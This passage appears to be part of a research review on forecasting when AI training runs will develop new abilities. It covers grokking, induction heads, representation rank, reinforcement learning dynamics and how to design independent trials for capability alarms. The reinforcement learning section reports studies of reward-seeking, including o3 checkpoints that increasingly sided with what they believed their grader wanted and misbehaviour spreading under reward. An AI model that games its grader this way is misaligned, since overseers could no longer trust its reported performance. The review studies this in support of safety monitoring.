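The plan compares networks before and after grokking, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown that the similarities give advance warning.

Only the configuration trained on 40 percent of the number pairs produced enough grokked networks for the comparison, and all 120 pairs in it failed the precision check. Opus and Lu estimate that ordinary rounding alone would cause differences about 57 times as large as the check allowed, but they didn't change the limit and recorded the outcome as "undetermined".

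A later audit found a more serious problem. The code reordered the weights but not the biases, the constants added at each unit, so the reordered network no longer computed the same function as the original. The researchers' own check missed this because it scrambled a network and restored it with the same faulty code.

They list seven departures from the plan, including the faulty reordering. These are some of the others:

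| Registered plan | What they did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Save the first checkpoint after memorization and after grokking | Saved them 499 and 999 epochs late | The comparison is between different moments |
| Check beforehand how large a change the test could detect | Checked afterward | The test had no chance of detecting the changes they simulated |
| Give the control networks consistently relabeled answers | Gave each question a random answer | An improvement, because relabeled answers still follow a rule that a network can learn |
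| Sample some of the possible groups of networks in a secondary analysis | Calculated all of them | More exact than planned |

About four hours after seeing the results, Opus and Lu added a criterion that the data could pass, which required only that both levels of precision lead to the same reordering. Under this criterion, they found no change in how far the distribution was from a single peak. Its spread had grown by a factor of 5.6, but that is hard to interpret because the reordering was faulty. They call the analysis exploratory because they wrote the criterion after seeing the data, the measurement was invalid, and several planned controls never ran.

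Opus and Lu's project differs from Howe's mostly in the work done before registration. By the time of the gates, Howe had tried the alarm on 30 successful runs and on blocked ones. Opus and Lu registered a measurement whose basic properties they hadn't yet checked. Their record is still useful because readers can see from the dates which criterion came first. Without the dates, readers could have mistaken the later criterion for the original.

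### Has anyone repeated the result?

No one else appears to have published a test of Howe's forecasting rule. The closest evidence comes from public language models whose developers released checkpoints saved throughout training.

Howe examined three model families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, and reports that the previous-token head formed before copying appeared in all of them. The clearest case is an OLMo-2 checkpoint after one billion training tokens, which had the head but could not yet copy. The Pythia results differed from Howe's registered prediction in that the head formed earlier and the loss was a stronger competing indicator than expected.

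These models can confirm the order of events, but their checkpoints are too far apart to test the proportional law well. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine additional seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, making ten runs per size. Those runs would be ideal for repeating Howe's comparison between seeds, except that they have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, and later ones come every 1,000 steps. If copying appeared at step 1,000, the law would place the alarm at about step 840, inside the same interval. The gap between alarm and copying would typically span 1,000 steps only if copying appeared after about step 6,400. The first OLMo models are even less suitable. Aoyama and colleagues note that the earliest OLMo checkpoint came after about 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to see the transition.

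*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared when induction heads, previous-token heads and heads that attend to the current token formed in three models with about a billion parameters each. The order differed in each model, and in Pythia all three types reached their milestones at the same checkpoint, after about 6 billion tokens. This doesn't directly contradict Howe, because the previous-token milestone required 30 strong heads, while copying may need only one or a few. It does show that the apparent order can depend on how researchers define when a circuit has formed.

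The evidence that copying depends on previous-token heads is stronger. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight of these heads from Pythia reduced its accuracy on an artificial copying test from 4.05 percent to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. OLMo showed the same pattern. In a third model, OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same drop, so that result is less convincing. All three models did poorly on the test even before any heads were removed.

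A component that a task requires can still be a poor predictor of when a model will learn the task. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Pythia models with different seeds learned a particular repetition task at widely varying points in training, and some of the smaller models never learned it. In one run, the previous-token and copying patterns that the task needed both appeared between two neighboring checkpoints. Pythia models usually begin attending to the preceding token by about step 2,000. An alarm triggered by the first attention head to do this would therefore give little information about when a run will learn the task, and it would be a false alarm in runs that never learn it.

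## Do indicators that work on toy tasks work on larger language models?

Howe's rule for forecasting when a network will learn to copy has passed its tests only on very small networks. Evidence from another indicator suggests that this success may not carry over to larger models. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, found a measurement that usually changed before small networks learned hard artificial tasks. In public language models trained on ordinary text, the same measurement gave no consistent warning.

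### Twenty-four abilities in each network

Billa trained each network on eight tasks at once, whereas most studies of grokking use only one. The tasks were copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic. Each had three levels of difficulty, such as adding one-, two- or three-digit numbers, making 24 abilities per network. The networks came in five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters.

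Billa dated each event at the first step where accuracy rose above 10 percent and stayed there for five checkpoints. All 24 abilities appeared at all five sizes, giving 120 events, the last at step 56,000. Billa puts the number of independent observations closer to 40, because the three levels of a task are closely related. Networks nearly always learned the four easy tasks (copying, reversing, comparing and parity) within 1,000 steps, while the four hard tasks mostly took thousands.

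The 10 percent mark is too low for some of the easy tasks. Billa treats the accuracy of a random guess as nearly zero, which is right for a network that outputs random characters. But once a network has learned that the answer to a parity question is either "odd" or "even", it can get about half of the questions right by guessing. Some of the easy events may therefore mark only when the network learned the answer format.

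Billa compared five indicators. The most successful was representation rank, which measures how many directions a network's internal states vary in. For each task, Billa recorded the last layer's internal states on 200 examples and measured their spread along each direction. If p_k is the share of the total spread that lies along direction k, then

rank = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

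The rank is 4 when four directions have equal shares and 1 when a single direction has the entire share. This rank is nearly the same quantity as the spectral entropy of Truong and colleagues, expressed as a number of directions.

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. In theory, it is the exponent λ in

volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum ∝ ε^λ

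If the loss curves upward like a bowl in d directions and is flat in all the others, λ is d/2. A higher λ means there are more directions in which a small change to the weights would harm the network. Billa estimated λ by taking 500 small, noisy training steps from a checkpoint, while pulling the weights back toward their starting values, and measuring how much the loss rose on average.

To test whether an indicator changed before performance did, Billa shifted its curve against the network's performance curve by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction. The indicator counted as a precursor if its changes correlated most strongly with later changes in performance and that correlation was stronger than 0.3. These are the results for the smallest network.

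| Indicator | What it measures | How often it led |
|---|---|---|
| Representation rank | Directions in which internal states vary | 86 percent |
| Fisher effective rank | Directions in which the slopes for single examples vary | About 62 percent |
| Gradient covariance rank | Directions in which the slopes for batches vary | About 50 percent |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | Steepest curvature of the loss | 17 percent |
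| Local learning coefficient | How tightly the loss constrains the weights | 0 of 24 cases |

On the hard tasks, rank changed before performance in every case at the two smallest sizes and in 75 percent of cases at the next two. Billa gives no figure for the largest network. The local learning coefficient changed at the same checkpoint as performance in 23 of the 24 cases, and later in the other. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) had found that the coefficient changed first in a small language model. Billa suggests that the difference comes from training on many tasks at once. But Billa's list of computing requirements includes the coefficient only for the smallest network, so this result may not hold at other sizes.

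A rate of 75 to 100 percent is weaker evidence than it appears, because 75 percent of four hard tasks is only three, and an indicator whose best match fell at a random shift would seem to lead about half of the time. The figures for the network with 25 million parameters are also inconsistent. Rank supposedly led in 25 percent of all cases and 75 percent of hard ones, which would be two of all eight tasks but three of the four hard ones.

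Billa's method also needs the complete curves, so it can describe the order of events after a run but can't be used as an alarm during one. Every ability appeared in every network, so there were no runs without a transition from which to measure a false-alarm rate. An alarm based on a fall in rank would probably do badly, because rank fell sharply within the first 200 steps for every task at every size, whether the network learned the task almost immediately or 50,000 steps later.

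### Rank could not predict which ability would come next

For modular arithmetic, the early fall in rank stopped at about 2 in every network, although the largest had 210 times as many parameters as the smallest. This would be expected if the networks represent the task on a circle, as Nanda and colleagues found, because a circle takes two dimensions. For sorting and multiplication, however, the minimum rank was higher in larger networks.

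Billa then tested whether the low point could predict which of two tasks a network would learn first. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Tasks compared | Order predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One easy and one hard | 88 percent |
| Two hard | 78 percent |
| Two easy | 27 percent |
| Two whose order reverses between network sizes | 26 percent |

The score of 88 percent adds little, because anyone who reads the task descriptions can guess that a network will learn to copy three digits before it learns to multiply. Billa says the same about most of the 78 percent score. The 27 percent score may partly reflect ties. At the middle level of difficulty, the largest network learned all four easy tasks by the same checkpoint, so there was no order among them to predict.

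The failure on reversals matters most to a developer, because someone training a model larger than any before it would want to know when the learning order seen in smaller models will stop holding. At the middle level, the smallest network learned addition at step 6,000 and modular arithmetic at step 8,000. The next size up learned modular arithmetic first, at step 6,000, and addition at step 8,500. The low point in rank was about 2 for modular arithmetic at every size and averaged about 4 for addition. An indicator that hardly changes with size predicts the same order at both sizes, so it must be wrong at one of them.

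### On ordinary text, the warning disappeared

Billa repeated the measurements on three public Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Seven sets of prompts replaced the artificial tasks, covering grammar, word analogies, arithmetic, learning from examples in the prompt, factual recall, logic and general text.

Some patterns carried over. In the two smaller models, rank fell by 50 to 75 percent within about the first 100 steps and then partly recovered. The final ranks of the seven prompt sets were also in the same order in both models.

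The warning that rank gave for individual abilities in toy tasks did not appear in the language models. In the 160-million-parameter model, rank changed after performance did. Results for the 410-million-parameter model were mixed. For the largest model, Billa examined 17 checkpoints around step 65,000, where arithmetic performance is known to change abruptly. Rank declined steadily for all seven prompt sets, and nothing distinguished the arithmetic prompts from the others.

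Billa's explanation is that ordinary training text has no boundaries between tasks. In the artificial experiment, every example began with the name of its task, and the prompts used to measure rank came from the same source as the training data. Pythia learned many abilities together from overlapping text, and Billa wrote its prompts separately. Mixing tasks can't be the whole reason, because the small networks also trained on all eight tasks at once, so the explanation depends on the task labels and on the match between prompts and training data.

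But the prompt sets were also small, with 16 prompts for learning from examples and 26 for logic, whereas Billa tested the small networks on 1,000 questions per ability. Estimates of rank and performance are noisy with so few prompts, and Billa acknowledges that larger sets might improve the results.

The checkpoints may also have been too far apart to show a warning. In Billa's smallest network, rank led the transition by a median of about 700 steps. A lead of that length could fall between two Pythia checkpoints, which are mostly 1,000 steps apart.

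A better measurement could recover the signal if the prompts or checkpoints were the problem, but if the cause is the lack of boundaries, rank is unsuitable for most of a language model's training. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by mixing Billa's labeled tasks into ordinary text and testing each task with 1,000 questions at closely spaced checkpoints. An indicator tied to a known mechanism has transferred somewhat better, since Howe also saw the previous-token head form before copying appeared in public models.

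### A developer has one run

Howe's forecast range relied on earlier runs with known outcomes. A developer can't train fifteen copies of its largest model to calibrate an alarm, so it has to use smaller models. That is safe only if runs resemble one another across seeds and model sizes.

The random seed made little difference in most of the 50 Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues trained, ten at each of five sizes. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000 regardless of size or seed, and final accuracy was usually similar across seeds. The two outliers both had loss spikes, and both were among the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Two in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 percent, so it is unclear whether outliers are more common in larger models.

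Two runs with similar average scores can also be right about different questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how runs with different random seeds answered individual questions, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5.

For some abilities, whether a model succeeds depends on its random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the transformers fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. As size increased, the share that succeeded mostly grew gradually. A researcher who trained one transformer per size would have seen a sudden jump, at a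 size that depended on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they randomized its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times and continued training each copy. The training data mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

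- With 5 percent MMLU questions, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format.
- With 10 percent, the copies split into one group near zero and another at 25 percent or more, which is the score for guessing among four options.
- With more than 20 percent, all 80 copies scored around 25 percent or higher.

The split also appeared in the loss, so the all-or-nothing score didn't cause it. But the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned the answer format, and randomizing two layers only imitates the variation between full training runs.

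When an ability appears in only some runs with identical settings, an indicator is more useful because the developer has to measure the run itself. The indicator is also harder to validate, because researchers need many runs of a similar model to learn how reliable it is. In the same experiment, a model three times as large scored around 25 percent or higher in all 80 copies at a share of 10 percent, so an indicator's hit rate and false-alarm rate on the smaller model might not apply to the larger one.

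The equation for when induction heads form needed no correction for models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is encouraging evidence that it holds across sizes. Few replicates exist at such sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, with 21 checkpoints each, but has not released them.

### Most feared abilities have no known component to watch

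Howe could build an indicator for copying because researchers already knew that an induction head needs a previous-token head. Nobody appears to have found a comparable component for a model's ability to break into computer networks.

OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability, "Critical", requires a model either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. An ability this broad probably depends on many skills, which a model may acquire at different times, so there may be no single component to look for.

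OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes internal tests that, over a few days in August 2026, showed large advances in an unreleased model's programming and cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements. The tests left time to act before release, but they could detect the ability only once the model had it.

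A general indicator such as rank can be used without knowing how an ability works, but it couldn't predict which ability would come next. Billa concludes that predicting the next ability may require a measurement built for the particular task.

### Abilities also arise in reinforcement learning

The test systems in the grokking and copying experiments learn from examples with known answers. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An indicator that works while a model learns to predict text may not work during reinforcement learning.

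Researchers have begun to borrow equations from evolutionary biology to describe this stage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework that measures which training pressures make a trait of a model more or less common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to make forecasts. Its basic equation is

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

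Here θ is the score that determines how likely a behavior is, π is how often the model currently shows it, and Ā is how much better than average the grader rates it. The learning rate η and the constant κ determine how fast θ changes.

The equation implies that rare behaviors change slowly. For the same advantage, the score of a behavior that appears in 1 of 1,000 answers changes 100 times more slowly than that of a behavior that appears in 1 of 10. Growth speeds up as the behavior becomes more common, so a long wait is followed by a rapid rise. A behavior that starts out ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to become common.

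The forecasts were fairly accurate. After fitting κη to a single run, the researchers used measurements from before reinforcement learning to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the real gains, which means they explained about 62 percent of the variation. The same method predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions.

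This approach works only for behavior that already occurs, because the equation predicts no change when π is zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point with a toy model. A trait that the grader doesn't reward can still spread if it tends to accompany rewarded answers, but a trait that no answer displays can't increase. A real language model might still develop a new behavior by combining old ones, which these equations would not predict.

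The natural indicator for a rare behavior is how often it occurs, but measuring this takes many samples. If a behavior appears in 1 of 1,000 answers, researchers need about 3,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

It is unclear how abrupt the changes in reinforcement learning are. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the most important part of the weight change follows an almost straight line. In tests on eight models, extrapolating from an early part of training preserved more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance. This suggests that early checkpoints contain much information about later ones. However, an ability can appear abruptly while the weights move steadily, as it does in sparse parity.

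Abrupt stages do occur in a simpler setting. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent learned to move around a grid. Its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, fell in sudden steps, and the local learning coefficient rose with each drop. This timing matches Billa's finding, and a rise that coincides with the drop wouldn't provide an early warning.

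Evidence from large commercial models is sparser. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four checkpoints from one run of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. Four checkpoints can show a trend but are too few to distinguish a gradual rise from a jump.

A better test would use many small runs in which the experimenter controls when the behavior takes over. In the toy model from the blog post *Physics of RL*, training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even if it starts out very rare. If this result holds in real networks, experimenters could use task variety and the starting frequency of reward-seeking as controls, like the dilution factor in the yeast experiments.

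### Abilities can disappear again

Dating an event by the first passed test can be misleading, because a network may later lose the ability, even during completely ordinary training.

*Natural Ungrokking* describes a language model with 11.5 million parameters that learned to continue sentences like "Sue cried because" with "she". By step 925, it followed this rule on 94 percent of new examples. By step 3,500, it almost always chose "he" instead, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. The loss showed no sign of the change. The model still handled sentences about boys correctly, so it hadn't lost the sentence pattern. The higher overall frequency of "he" in the text had overridden the rule.

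The researchers tracked this competition with a margin, the average of

log(probability of "she") − log(probability of "he")

on prompts with a girl's name. A positive margin means that the rule is winning. In the two runs where the measurement was valid, the margin crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and performance collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000. An alarm set at zero would therefore have given between 0 and 100 steps of warning. A steady decline toward zero might be visible earlier, but the registered test concerned only the crossing.

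The best predictor of whether a model would keep the rule was how often its training text showed the rule being followed. All nine models trained on a collection of simple children's stories, where such examples are common, kept the rule, while none of the models trained on web text did.

Changing the data directly had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced "an" with "a" before vowels in some of the text, the share they replaced determined how well the trained model followed the rule for "an".

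| Share of cases changed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96 percent |
| 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 75 percent | 29 percent |
| 90 percent | 13 percent |
| All | 0 percent |

This would be a good way to make a model lose an ability in a validation experiment, because the researchers changed only one word and several unrelated abilities stayed within 5 percentage points of normal. However, adding examples of "she" to the web text, at up to three times their frequency in the children's stories, did not reliably restore the pronoun rule.

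The same rise and fall appeared in public Pythia models, but only in the smaller ones. Smaller models lost more of the ability, and the loss had disappeared by 410 million parameters. A test on small models could therefore mislead a developer, because a small model may finish training without an ability that a larger one keeps. Researchers who score indicators should test for an ability throughout training and record when it ends as well as when it begins.

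### Forecasting by fine-tuning smaller models

Researchers can find out how close smaller models are to having an ability, instead of watching a large model for signs of it. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine proposed this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They found that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, lets smaller models do tasks that otherwise only larger ones can do.

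The method works as follows:

1. Take several models that are too small to do the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of each on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data, find how large a model has to be before it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve to these results and extend it to the case of no fine-tuning.

Suppose models of size 1 and above succeed after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, models of size 2 and above after 1,000, and models of size 3 and above after 100. The trend suggests that a model would have to be somewhat larger than size 3 to succeed without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, Snell and colleagues could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

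The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the basic idea, since increasing the share of MMLU questions improved the small model's results much as using a larger model did. At a share of 10 percent, however, the outcome depended on the seed, so fine-tuning only one copy per condition could misplace the threshold. The Beam forecasts of what further training will do rely on a related strategy, since they are based on an earlier stage of the same model.

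Unlike an internal indicator, fine-tuning doesn't require researchers to know the mechanism behind an ability, and it gives them a forecast before the large run begins, when plans are easiest to change. But it predicts the model size at which an ability will appear, not the training step, so developers can't use it to decide when to pause a run. It also requires a test of the ability and examples to train on. For a dangerous ability, this means deliberately teaching smaller models to do something harmful. Researchers need controls as well, such as tasks that larger models still can't do, to measure how often the method predicts an ability that doesn't appear.

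### Jumps between releases

The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests illustrate the difference between forecasting the abilities of finished models and raising an alarm during a training run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate jumped from 0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent for both Astra models, but each model contributes only one point to the curve.

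A model's ability can jump between releases without any transition during a training run. A developer may change the model's size, data, reinforcement learning and tools at once, and each change may bring a small improvement. The ability may also have grown steadily throughout the newer model's training. All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate the difference too, because breaking into a whole network requires success at every stage.

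Smoother measures can show progress that isn't visible in the success rate. The two newer models both had perfect success rates, but the median time to break in fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. Similar measurements of partial progress by GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models might have made the first jump less surprising.

Conversely, an ability may appear abruptly within a training run but seem to grow gradually from one release to the next, for example if each new model reaches the same transition earlier and then has more time to improve. Comparing releases therefore can't confirm or rule out a transition within a run.

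Testing an internal indicator requires a transition within a training run, with checkpoints saved before and after it. The institute tested finished models, so its results can't show whether any indicator would have risen before a transition. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". His forecast about future models was wrong, and fine-tuning smaller models might have improved it. To find out whether an indicator could have given warning during training, OpenAI would have to run the same test, with partial credit for each stage, on checkpoints saved throughout the runs that produced the newer models.

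## What would a study have to show before a developer could rely on an indicator?

An alarm that stops a large training run costs the developer money and delays its work, while a missed transition may do far more harm to other people. Before relying on an indicator, the developer would need to know that a single rule, fixed in advance, detects nearly every transition to a named ability and rarely raises an alarm in other runs. The rule would also need to work when the training recipe and model size change. Howe's gates provide some of this evidence for copying in very small networks. Researchers could gather the rest in seven stages, starting with the cheapest, to rule out a poor indicator before spending much on it.

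| Stage | What researchers do | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | Name the ability and write the test that dates its arrival | Nobody can say whether an alarm was right |
| 2. Replicate | Train many seeds, with blocked runs and look-alikes | The indicator responds to ordinary training, or to one component of the ability |
| 3. Freeze | Fix every constant, then train new runs | The earlier success came from picking the threshold afterward |
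| 4. Hand over | Let an independent party train and hold hidden runs | The rule depended on its designers' choice of runs |
| 5. Change the recipe | Vary the data, optimizer and other settings | The rule needs new calibration after each such change |
| 6. Change the size | Test on larger and larger models | Developers can't trust the rule beyond the last size it passed |
| 7. Record | Log forecasts on real mid-sized runs without acting on them | The experiments left out something that matters in real training |

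### From a named ability to a frozen rule

Developers have already begun the first stage. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance. It also describes tests that simulate a threat from end to end. For example, assessors could ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and compare their success rates.

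Nobody could repeat such a slow test at hundreds of checkpoints. Researchers need a quick automatic test to find when the event occurs, and they should compare it with the slow test at a few checkpoints. If the two disagree, an indicator could predict the quick test's results perfectly and still give no warning of the danger.

Howe thinks the most practical thing developers could take from the project is a library of blocked runs for the second stage. In principle, developers can build such runs at any model size. Look-alikes are harder to make because the experimenter has to know which components the ability uses, then design data that rewards those components for another reason, as Howe's trap language did.

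An indicator can look excellent at first and still fail the third stage. The probe that failed Howe's confirmation test had earlier given a lead of 34,200 steps in Howe's first validation, the longest of any indicator in the project.

### Letting someone else hold the answers

Howe chose the settings, trained the networks and scored the forecasts. Nuclear engineers separated these jobs when they tested how reliably ultrasound could find cracks in reactor vessels. Starting in the 1970s, the international Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC) sent thick steel test pieces from one inspection team to the next. The teams did not know how many flaws the steel contained or where they were. After the inspections, the organizers cut the steel open to find out. In the first round, a procedure based on the American inspection code of the time missed some large flaws, while other techniques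 did much better.

A similar trial for training runs would need an independent laboratory to train the networks and date each event. An indicator's designers would submit a program instead of a list of alarms. The laboratory would feed checkpoints to the program one at a time, so it could not use later measurements to decide whether an earlier alarm should have sounded. The laboratory would also keep the proportion of blocked runs secret.

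A 2020 NeurIPS competition used part of this format. Entrants submitted code that predicted how well trained networks would generalize, and the organizers ran it on unseen networks. They scored each entry on how much it revealed about generalization beyond what the training settings already did. Scoring indicators this way would address the main doubt about the early loss oscillations of Notsawo and colleagues, which is that they may only reflect the learning rate and weight decay. The winning entry relied partly on how well a network's internal states separate the classes, much like Golwala's ratio. However, the competition only tested predictions about finished networks, so it provided no evidence about lead times.

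If a rule passes the third stage and fails the fourth, the hidden runs probably included a kind of run its designers hadn't considered. The laboratory could release half of the hidden runs after scoring so that the designers can see why the rule failed. It should keep the other half sealed, because designers can tune a new rule to any runs they have seen.

### How many hidden runs?

Engineers who inspect aircraft and spacecraft parts often require a method to detect at least 90 percent of flaws of a given size, with 95 percent confidence. The simplest way to show this is to find 29 flaws out of 29. A method that finds only 90 percent of flaws would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. The same calculation applies to an indicator tested on 29 hidden runs that each contain a transition. A transition should count as caught only if the alarm leaves enough time to act, such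 as the 500 steps a developer might need to run further tests.

The trial also needs controls. The earlier calculation showed that 59 controls without a false alarm are enough to put the false-alarm rate below 5 percent, so the smallest trial has 88 runs. But many good rules would fail this trial. A rule that catches 99 percent of transitions and has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have a 75 percent chance of catching all 29 transitions and a 55 percent chance of raising no false alarms in the 59 controls. It would pass both parts only 41 percent of the time.

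A larger trial can allow a few mistakes and give the same assurance.

| Transitions | Misses allowed | Controls | False alarms allowed | Total runs | Chance that this very good rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 59 | 0 | 88 | 41 percent |
| 46 | 1 | 93 | 1 | 139 | 70 percent |
| 61 | 2 | 124 | 2 | 185 | 85 percent |

The organizers must choose a row before they score anything. If they start with 29 transitions, see one miss and then extend the trial to 46, a poor rule gets two chances to pass, so the confidence is lower than 95 percent.

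Like the earlier control counts, these figures assume independent runs, and runs that share a recipe may not be. A better design would therefore use about 60 recipes, each with one transition and two controls, and leave the replicates to the second stage.

### What would the runs cost?

With networks as small as Ootani's, the largest trial in the table would take about a day on one ordinary processor, even if each control ran ten times as long as a run with a transition. For copying, Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card.

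For a model with one billion parameters, a common estimate of the number of calculations is

6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 10⁹ parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations. A modern graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second would need about 83 hours. If each control runs twice as long as a run with a transition, the trial requires as much computing as 309 ordinary runs, or about 26,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per hour, the trial would cost roughly $64,000. The calibration runs and the measurements would require additional computing, but the trial itself would use less than 0.04 percent of the computing in a training run of 10²⁶ calculations.

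If training tokens increase in proportion to parameters, a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much computing. The same trial would then cost about $6.4 million at 10 billion parameters and $640 million at 100 billion. A large developer could afford the full trial at one billion parameters and perhaps at 10 billion, but evidence about larger models would have to come from a few runs.

### Changing the recipe and the size

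Howe's experiments on grokking in image recognition show that changing the training recipe can make an indicator fail. One forecaster combined several measurements and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60 percent of the delay before grokking, with no false alarms in the blocked controls. Howe then calibrated it on ordinary runs and tested it on runs that held the total size of the weights at a level where untreated networks never generalized. The forecaster no longer gave useful warnings, because it relied on measurements such as weight size to avoid false alarms and the intervention had changed those measurements.

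A simpler probe of the network's internal states still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms in look-alikes. Howe's best compromise combined such a probe with a range of workable weight sizes, which was taken from earlier work on the mechanism rather than fitted to the new runs. This rule gave 12,400 steps of warning under the same changes and missed no transitions.

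This kind of failure is dangerous because the developer could mistake a disabled alarm's silence for safety. Howe therefore recommends retesting a rule after any change that could alter how quickly the ability develops. Developers change their recipes often, so the fifth stage should include changes like those they have recently made, as well as changes that are easy to make in a toy network.

The sixth stage has hardly begun. Howe's first gate widened the network by only a quarter, from 256 to 320 units. A more demanding test would calibrate the rule on models of 10 and 100 million parameters, freeze it, and apply it at one billion. If the rule passed, the researchers could try ten transitions at 10 billion. Catching all ten would show only that the rule catches at least 74 percent of transitions, but the trials could also show whether the alarm was coming later or the threshold had drifted.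 If the drift were steady, the researchers could correct for it and test the corrected rule at the next size.

At each model size, the study should compare the indicator with a forecast that doesn't use the model's internals. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple power law describes how the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks changes with the training budget, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. An indicator adds little when such a curve already predicts an ability well, so the study should include abilities that depart from the curve.

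### Recording forecasts before acting on them

In the last stage, a developer would run the rule on mid-sized models it is training anyway. For each alarm, the program would record the predicted ability, the range of training steps in which it should appear, and the probability that it will. An outside party would hold the records, and the training team wouldn't see them until the run was over.

The secrecy is necessary because if the team acts on an alarm, for example by changing the data, and the ability never appears, nobody can tell whether the action prevented it or the alarm was false. Where secrecy would be unsafe, the developer could continue one copy of the run unchanged in a secure environment, though that requires extra computing.

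Real training includes events that small experiments usually leave out, such as hardware failures, restarts from older checkpoints and changes in the data mix. An indicator that responds to these events would fail this stage even if it had passed all the others. If the named ability appears in none of the mid-sized runs, this stage can measure how often the indicator raises false alarms, but not whether it would detect the transition.

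### How costs should set the threshold

A lower alarm threshold catches more transitions and causes more needless pauses, so the best setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let a needless pause cost 1 unit, and let a missed transition cost M units more than one the developer was warned about. If b is the share of runs with a transition coming, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the average cost of mistakes per run is

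b(1 − h)M + (1 − b)f

Suppose a transition is coming in 5 percent of runs, and the developer can choose among three thresholds.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average cost if M = 1 | If M = 10 | If M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 percent | 1 percent | 0.03 | 0.21 | 2.01 |
| Medium | 85 percent | 5 percent | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Low | 97 percent | 30 percent | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

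The medium threshold is best when a missed transition is between about 3 and 40 times as bad as a needless pause. Above that, the developer should choose the low threshold, although it would raise nearly six false alarms for every correct one. A developer that considers the ability catastrophic should therefore be willing to accept mostly false alarms.

A developer could tolerate frequent false alarms by keeping the first response small. An alarm at the low threshold could trigger a day of extra tests on a checkpoint, and the developer would pause only if those tests or a second indicator supported the alarm.

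The right threshold depends as much on the share of runs with a transition as on the consequences of errors. If the share is 0.5 percent instead of 5, a missed transition has to be about ten times as harmful to justify the same threshold. For a new ability, the developer has to guess this share. The developer also has to judge how harmful a missed transition would be, and part of that harm falls on people outside the company, while the company pays for the pause. A developer that sets the threshold alone therefore has a reason to set it too high, so an outside body should have a say before the run begins.

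### When an indicator becomes a trigger

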